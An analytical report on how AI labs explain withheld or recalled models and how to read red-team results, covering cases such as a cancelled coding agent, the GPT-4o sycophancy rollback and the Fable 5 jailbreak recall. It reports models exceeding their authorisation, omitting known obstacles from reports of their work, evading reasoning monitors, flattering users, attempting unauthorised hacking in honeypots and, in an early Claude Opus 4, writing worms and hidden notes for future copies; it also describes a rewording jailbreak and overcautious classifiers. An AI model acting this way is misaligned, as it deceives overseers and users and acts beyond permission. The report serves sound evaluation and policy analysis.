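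OpenAI judged the next Astra on whether it obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. It almost certainly has test results for both, because it tested GPT-6 Astra on the same two qualities. The GPT-6 Astra card's restriction tests include a honeypot, a planted temptation that a well-behaved model should leave alone, and one of its deception tests involves a broken search tool. OpenAI also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

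One reason to keep the results private is that the version OpenAI tested may have been unfinished, and its scores might have given a misleading impression of later models built on the same base. Another is that a published failure rate invites comparison with rivals that publish nothing. Security justified withholding the names of the products that GPT-6 Astra broke into, but it is a weak reason to withhold these results, because knowing how often a model misreports its work doesn't help anyone attack a computer.

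OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card dated nine days after the cancellation, has a test called "Blocker Deception" where the GPT-6 Astra card had one called "Coding Deception". A blocker is something that stops a model from finishing its work. OpenAI may have introduced the test because of what it saw in GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may already have been working on it for months.

### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar

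The question became more pressing on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, when OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to the card's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

OpenAI's release post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, traced this regression to two tests, in which the models more often failed to mention a problem such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. In simulated workplace tasks, the models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra.

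OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users what had happened, and this kind of failure was one of OpenAI's two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The two decisions may be consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra left out obstacles in 10 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in 15 per cent and GPT-6.1 Astra in 40 per cent. A fixed limit of 20 per cent would allow both released models and rule out the cancelled one. But if the rate for GPT-6.1 Astra was also 15 per cent, then OpenAI either relaxed its limit, cancelled the model mainly because it exceeded its authorisation, or decided that the new instructions in Codex were a good enough fix. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart only with the score for GPT-6.1 Astra, which is missing from the release post. OpenAI instead compared the new models with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1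 Sol.

The available evidence slightly favors a consistent standard. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have improved on scope, and OpenAI had a partial remedy for the omissions and said it had started asking for stronger evidence. But Jain had presented honest reporting as a requirement in its own right. The instructions work in Codex, but other companies that build products on the model would presumably have to write their own.

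thezvi raises a further difficulty. Tests should become more misleading as models improve, he argues, so a new model that only matches the old one's scores is losing ground. OpenAI's own findings give this some support, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test can get the same score as its predecessor while behaving worse at work. This is a good reason to give the similar scores less weight, though it doesn't show that the model's conduct in ordinary use has deteriorated. It also means that a fixed pass mark can become easier to meet without anyone at the lab deciding to lower it.

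OpenAI was much more open about the faults of GPT-6.2 Astra than about those of the model it cancelled. Besides the omissions, it disclosed that the new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted what they refuse.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's fullest explanation of a behaviour problem is about a model it had already released. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

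A short post followed on 29 April, and a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, described OpenAI's pre-launch checks on 2 May. Automated evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test, which compared the responses of a small share of users who got the new version with those of users who kept the old one. Some experts who talked to the model thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery, so it had no measurement of the problem to weigh against the good results. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

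OpenAI thought the flattery came from a new reward it had added to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI still did not publish the size of the A/B test, the number of experts who had doubts, or any measure of how much more the new version flattered people. But readers learned how the decision had gone wrong, which OpenAI has not told them about GPT-6.1 Astra. They could also compare the account with their own conversations. With so many examples in circulation, OpenAI could hardly have satisfied them by saying only that the update had missed its bar.

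In that post, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them well and the A/B tests looked good. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for such behaviour, so this promise is probably the nearest thing to a published rule behind the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had let good metrics outweigh the testers' unease in 2025, but in 2026 it kept its promise and gave more weight to the model's bad behaviour than to its improvement at finishing tasks. The promise doesn't establish how bad such problems have to be to block a launch.

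### The early version of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic published an outside tester's advice not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. The tester was Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. Apollo advised against deploying the model even inside the company, because it so often schemed and deceived in situations where deception would help it. In some runs the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

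Anthropic reported all of this in the system card for the version it later released. It explained that the early version had been far too willing to obey harmful instructions, and that Apollo's scenarios often told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Anthropic said further training had largely corrected the fault.

The explanation makes sense, and Apollo could have checked it by rerunning the scenarios with the finished model. The card included no such rerun, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests of the later version. Readers still learned who did the testing, what that organisation recommended, and roughly what kind of situation provoked the behaviour. For GPT-6.1 Astra, news reports mention only internal tests, although both AISI and Apollo had tested the alignment of GPT-6 Astra.

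### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI had promised to release an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anybody could download, in the summer of 2025. After one postponement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second in July and gave no new date. He said that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and that it could not take a model back after releasing it, as the Russian news site Rambler reported in *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. He named no finding, so the delay may have followed a worrying result, or the tests may just not have been finished.

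The stated reason was still sound. OpenAI can add a classifier to ChatGPT or restore an older version after launch, but it can't stop users from removing an open-weight model's protections through further training. Tests of how well such a model refuses harmful requests therefore reveal little about the eventual risk.

OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, in two sizes, together with a study by Wallace and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers trained the model as a capable attacker might. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises in which it could write and run code. They then compared the results with those of other models.

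The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in both areas. It added slightly to the biology capabilities available from other open-weight models but did not greatly advance the state of the art. OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights. Three outside groups of experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggested changes.

This is a much better disclosure than the July announcement, because it contains a test, baselines, and a threshold that would have counted against release. Its main weakness is that the attacker was simulated. A real attacker with more money, better data or a newer training method might get more out of the same weights, which will still be available. The study also supports the decision to release the model but doesn't show what OpenAI knew when it decided to wait.

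### Anthropic's "Model 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a model, "Model 2", that it had no current plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the model seemed more powerful than Mythos, the top of Anthropic's range. Model 2 brought a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

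Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the experimental versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. By that account, Anthropic had no planned release to hold back, and its decision didn't follow from a failed test. News of the model came about a week after OpenAI had announced the August delay of GPT-6 Astra, so it was natural to assume that Anthropic was also withholding a dangerous model.

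More worryingly, Anthropic was less confident in this report's assessment of the model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' capabilities. It also raised its overall estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Those are reasons for caution about a model that staff already use every day, and keeping it from the public does not address them.

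### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's first well-known decision to hold back a model was based on harms it expected but had not measured. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI said people might use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse, so it published only a much smaller version and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

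OpenAI published evidence that the model was good at language, including benchmark results and sample texts, but no trial in which people tried to run a disinformation campaign with it. Over the following months it released larger and larger versions while outside researchers studied the risks. It released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Releasing the model in stages let OpenAI look for signs of harm before each release, but OpenAI had not specified beforehand what would make it stop.

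### The disclosures compared

In the table, "yes" means the lab gave a specific answer, and "partly" means it gave only a general one. The entries cover only the lab's explanation for its decision, not everything it published about the model. Model 2 gets "n/a" where a question assumes a safety finding, because Anthropic did not give one as its reason.

| Case | Behaviour or danger | Test | Runs | Baseline | Pass mark | Testers | Remedy | Condition for release |
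|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 announcement | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Open-weight model, August 2025 study | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a | Yes |
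| Model 2, 2026 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | No |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |

Labs usually describe the problem and say something about the remedy, but they rarely give the number of runs or the pass mark. Outsiders need both to judge whether a decision was strict or lenient. OpenAI's "extremely high bar" for GPT-6.1 Astra may well have been high, but outsiders can't compare it with other standards.

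How much detail labs give also depends more on whether they released a model than on how serious the problem was. The only explanation with a clear pass mark is the open-weight study, which justified a release. Anthropic published Apollo's verdict on the early Claude Opus 4 in the card for the version it released. GPT-6.1 Astra, which had no release to justify, has the thinnest record of the three. Labs have an obvious reason to behave this way, because a company that releases a powerful model has to persuade customers, regulators and critics that the model is safe enough, whereas few people demand proof that a company was right to be careful.

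This gap in the public record also makes released models harder to judge, because outsiders see behaviour scores almost entirely from models that passed. They don't know what a failing score looks like, so they can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed comfortably or barely. One set of results from GPT-6.1 Astra would make every later OpenAI card easier to interpret.

### Admitting a defect and announcing a dangerous ability

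The labs' explanations also differ in how they affect the company's reputation. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because the model might be extremely good at hacking. Many customers want that ability for their own defence, and a model that can break into a browser is probably also good at ordinary programming. In its release-day overview, OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence described it as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A reader could take the second sentence as a warning or as further evidence of the model's capability. The GPT-2 announcement and the open-weight delay could also be read both ways. Rambler quoted Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, calling the delayed open-weight model "phenomenal".

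An agent that exceeds its authorisation and gives a poor account of its work is much harder to advertise. Companies buy agents so they can hand over tasks without watching every step, and this defect makes that unsafe. The admission may also hurt other products, because OpenAI intended to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. The timing was awkward too, because Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and was already using Altman's public support for a slowdown as an argument, as Engadget reported.

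Announcing a dangerous ability can also hurt a lab, since a Critical rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards and invites scrutiny. thezvi gave OpenAI credit for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement, when it could have dodged the question. And a lab can do some advertising while admitting a defect. The day before OpenAI's developer conference, Jain told customers that the new model was less lazy and that the company had very high standards. Admitting a fault is also less painful when nobody has bought the model. The GPT-4o rollback was more embarrassing, because users had found the fault and OpenAI had to admit that some of its testers had sensed it beforehand.

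OpenAI publishes unflattering numbers about models it sells, such as the 23.5 per cent of cases in which GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around a warning, so embarrassment doesn't fully explain the missing figures on GPT-6.1 Astra. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI writes system cards for models it releases and has no routine for reporting on the ones it drops.

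## The recall of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The order followed a finding by Amazon researchers about the model's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, whereas a lab that holds back its own model normally accepts the finding it cites. Because they disagreed, both sides had to explain themselves, and outsiders now know more about the Amazon finding than about the tests that ended GPT-6.1 Astra, although the Amazon paper remains unpublished.

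### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Mythos models to find and patch software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. According to an open letter quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers blocked so many harmless security requests that professionals joked about them on launch day.

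The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* emphasises that none of them found a universal jailbreak. But AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, highlights this result, which comes from the model's own documentation. Anthropic had warned at launch that no company could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

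In the days after the release, Amazon's researchers reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused, and the model then did security work that Anthropic had designed the safeguards to block. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading labs' models. The contact sounds more deliberate in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which says that Amazon called officials to share a report and that at least five other companies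 called them as well.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and offered no details of the threat. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

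### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the directive that the models might be used by military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Reuters saw the directive and described it in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick relied on a power in a 2018 export-control law that, according to one expert, the Commerce Department had never used. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specifics.

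David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller explanation on social media the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. He also argued that Anthropic could hardly call a way around the guardrails unimportant when it had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) offers some support for part of this account, citing a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

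Other reports suggest that the jailbreak wasn't the only reason. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, describe an earlier dispute over access to Mythos. Officials had approved 111 organisations, but Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

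These reasons require different evidence. A jailbreak of Fable 5 could justify withdrawing that model, but it doesn't easily explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to vetted users. Suspicions about China would explain the order on Mythos 5, but Amazon's test is not evidence for or against them. The finding most likely gave officials an opportunity to do something that some of them already wanted to do.

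In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

### Anthropic's account and the outside review

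Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. In the demonstration it saw, the jailbreak found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without one. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent legal process, but it objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a finding. It predicted that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

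Anthropic published a second, more detailed account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. It disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which it hadn't mentioned in its first statement. It called the behaviour a borderline case. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to reduce the chance of letting a dangerous one through. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got into this margin but didn't reach the dangerous abilities beyond it.

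Anthropic had also shown the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who helped create the Pentagon's first programme for paying outsiders to report security flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Amazon's researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They needed several manual steps to turn Fable 5's output into scripts for testing patches. Moussouris thought the model had done exactly what defenders need, and that removing this ability would make it worse at repairing software.

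Moussouris went too far in denying that this was a "guardrail bypass". Fable 5 refused a request and then did the work when the researchers rephrased it. Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass, and Moussouris had introduced the paper as research on guardrail bypass techniques. A safeguard did fail, but it is much less clear that the failure gave anyone something dangerous.

Her review is the best public description of the test, but she was not a neutral reviewer. Anthropic chose her and supplied the paper, though she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had also spent years trying to narrow export controls on security tools. Her review is also limited because she reported no tests of her own. An administration source called her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but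 that has no bearing on whether she described the paper correctly.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had just over 40 signatures on 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could all do what had alarmed the government. Many of them work with such models, so their opinion deserves some weight, and the letter is good evidence of what security professionals think these models can do. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so the letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found.

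In an account reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If true, this would make the government's case much stronger, but no published evidence supports it. Axios had reported only that the other companies called officials, not that they had found the same thing as Amazon. Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could search the whole core of an operating system for bugs, and that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack.

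### Why the baseline decided the argument

A jailbreak of Fable 5 helps an attacker only if it provides something they couldn't already get elsewhere, so Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the least capable. Kimi is open-source, so the US government has no practical way to recall it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* points out that Anthropic tried only a handful of models, and that attackers may have had such help for months or even years.

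If Anthropic's results are correct, Amazon's demonstration added almost nothing to the tools already available. But the administration was using a different baseline. An official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The official was comparing the underlying models' peak capabilities, whereas Anthropic compared what the models had done in Amazon's test.

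Both comparisons can be correct. A jailbreak can reveal little of consequence in one test, yet the same technique might unlock more dangerous abilities. Amazon's test was poorly suited to settling that, because every model could find the flaws, so the test couldn't show whether a jailbroken Fable 5 would also find much harder ones. Anthropic wrote that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, but that could be true simply because nobody had given Fable 5 a task that required them.

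A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. Suppose researchers collected 20 such flaws and used the same technique to see how many Fable 5 would find. If it found 15, the government would have had a strong case for acting quickly. If it found none, even with skilled people trying variations, Anthropic could reasonably have called the jailbreak minor. Neither side appears to have published such a test.

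Anthropic also left out details that would help others judge its baseline. It didn't publish how many attempts each model needed, how much guidance the testers gave, or whether they had pointed the weaker models to the flaw before asking for an exploit, which would have made the task much easier. These omissions matter less for judging whether other models could find the flaws, since Moussouris also thought that other leading models would.

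The government never explained publicly why it applied its standard to only one company. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, CNAS reports, and that model stayed on sale. A possible reason, based on the official's remark about the Mythos bar, is that the safeguards on Fable 5 restricted access to more dangerous abilities. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the red-team reports behind the decision and asked whether the worrying ability was unique to one developer's model. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), set a deadline of 26 June.

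### What CAISI found

Government testers at CAISI were well placed to settle the argument. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI appears to have published no statement of its own on the model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports the ban.

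Outsiders therefore have only the company's summary of a verdict in its favour. Kessler implied that CAISI had supplied the assessment behind the order. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI might have considered the model very dangerous and its safeguards very strong. But the verdict the company relayed covers only how well the safeguards work, not whether weaker models can do what Fable 5 did for Amazon.

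*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, summarises Anthropic's announcement and states CAISI's agreement as fact. A reader might also mistake this for a second source and think the verdict is better supported than it is.

In late July the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. This independent evidence supports Anthropic's general claim about the strength of its safeguards. However, FAR.AI tested a version of Fable 5 that Anthropic had already repaired, and it was looking for reliable ways to get help with serious attacks. A model could do well on that test and still have narrow gaps like the one Amazon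 found.

### The repair and the return

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered the company no hearing or appeal.

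Officials had reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for now. They settled for a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence of how well it blocks others. When it blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

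The repair is odd given Anthropic's own argument. The company's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so sending the request to Opus 4.8 may do little to stop an attacker who wants that particular help. The new classifier makes more sense as protection against attackers who try the technique on harder targets, and as a concession to get the order lifted.

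The fix also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the model now flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted this. Her initial claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" was too strong if the 99 per cent figure is right, but she was correct that the fix would hinder defenders.

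### The jailbreak severity framework

Much of the dispute was about the word "serious", for which the two sides had no common definition. Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. It outlined the idea on 30 June, and Anthropic published a fuller draft in July. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker must then know enough to pick out the parts that work.
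- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to carrying out a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that took specialists months to develop, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

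Assessors add up the scores and convert the sum into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level: Informational (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). A jailbreak at each level is several times more serious than one at the level below. Assessors can't lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if a jailbreak has no quick remedy or reveals an important new flaw in widely used software.

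Capability gain matters most, because a score of 0 there ends the calculation and makes the finding Informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered Log4Shell at that time would have given an attacker something new, but the same discovery today would add nothing because every scanner already detects the flaw.

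### Scoring the Amazon finding

Applied to the Amazon finding, the draft gives roughly the following scores.

| Criterion | Likely score | Reason | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Weaker models find the same flaws and reproduce the exploit demonstration | Anthropic's tests; Moussouris and the open letter agree, without published tests |
| Breadth | Low, but above 0 | The technique worked on several flaws, though for one kind of task | Anthropic and Moussouris |
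| Ease of weaponisation | Low to middling | Rewording a request takes little skill, but the researchers then needed several manual steps | Moussouris |
| Discoverability | Full | The idea is simple, and the press described it within days | Moussouris and news reports |

The finding is rated CJS-0, and the last three rows don't count. The rating depends on the first row, capability gain, for which the only reported test results are Anthropic's. If the same technique got Fable 5 to find flaws that only Mythos could otherwise find, capability gain might rise to 3 or 4. The other scores would then count, including full marks for discoverability, and the finding could land near the top of the scale.

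The exploit demonstration is the hardest part to classify. Anthropic's July draft treats finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk, but lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. By that list, at least one of the outputs was arguably more than routine defence, although a script that tests a patch can look much like a simple exploit. The demonstration would still score 0 for capability gain if Haiku 4.5 could write it just as easily.

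Moussouris defended Fable 5 partly by arguing that nobody could fix the behaviour without harming defenders. Under the draft, the lack of a quick remedy is a reason to raise a jailbreak's severity, so her argument would also support a higher rating.

### Criticisms of the framework

A score of 0 for capability gain omits useful information, because a technique that has produced only trivial help so far may produce dangerous help when someone tries it on a harder problem. The draft lets assessors raise a level if they think the criteria underestimate the risk, but it doesn't require them to test variations first. CNAS proposed that the government, as a standard step, reproduce the attack and its variants and try them on models from across the industry.

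Because the baseline moves, new jailbreaks can score lower over time while the total danger grows. If one company releases a model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models score as less severe, because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The score fairly measures what one more jailbreak adds, but not the total danger. A lab can even lower the score of a future jailbreak by releasing a more capable model of its own.

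The most obvious objection is that a developer is helping to write the scale others will judge it by. Techzine called this a bid to write the rulebook for the industry. Anthropic would use the scores to decide how urgently to respond to jailbreaks of its own models, and it has a commercial interest in keeping them low. The rule against lowering the final level offers limited protection, because an assessor can still be lenient on each criterion. In Anthropic's favour, it published the draft for criticism, involved the company that had reported the problem, and called for binding rules that apply to every developer. It also knows more about its models than anyone else.

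CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring instead. Its four criteria are universality (how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on), depth (whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long agentic task), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting output is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, though it matters for hacking, where a real attack may take hundreds of steps. Help that people can already get elsewhere scores low on unlocks, as it does on capability gain, so the Amazon finding would probably get similar scores on both scales if they used the same test results.

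Government scoring would remove the developer's conflict of interest, but it would have had its own problems in June 2026. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, the National Security Agency had been pushing for controls before Amazon called, and CAISI was reportedly under orders not to publish. CNAS proposes that the assessors authorise public disclosure where it is safe. Without such disclosure, outsiders would have had to trust the government's score, as they had to trust Anthropic's baseline.

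## What red-team numbers can and cannot show

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models was hard to judge partly because the company didn't publish how many attempts each model had needed. Many red-team results omit this too. A percentage means little unless readers know how many runs it is based on and what the testers counted as a failure. OpenAI and its outside testers published enough about GPT-6 Astra to show how much these details matter.

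### Zero failures and the rule of three

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would hack systems without permission in a similar situation. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges in which a model proves its success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI then planted a second flag in the systems surrounding the challenge, where a model could get it only by hacking something it had no permission to attack. On 1 September OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the second flag in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. Both models ran without their production safeguards.

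A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The true rate, p, is the share of runs in which the model would misbehave if the testers could repeat the test forever. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the highest rate that a clean record leaves open is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

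(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three estimates how high a model's failure rate could still be, at 95 per cent confidence, after a series of independent runs with no failures. The estimate is three divided by the number of runs, which gives 3 per cent for 100 runs and 15 per cent for 20. The exact figure for 20 runs is 14 per cent, so a lab that saw no failures in 20 runs hasn't ruled out a model that fails about one time in seven.

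OpenAI did not state how many times it ran the honeypot test, but its other figures imply a minimum. It reported in the system card that Astra properly solved 1.3 per cent of the assigned problems. One success in 74 runs would round to 1.4 per cent, so OpenAI must have done at least 75 runs, which puts the upper limit at about 4 per cent. It also wrote that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2 per cent of cases on this test, which requires about 400 runs, although some may have used lower reasoning settings. If all 400 were clean, the limit falls to about 0.75 per cent. Both estimates assume that OpenAI's percentages are simple counts divided by runs.

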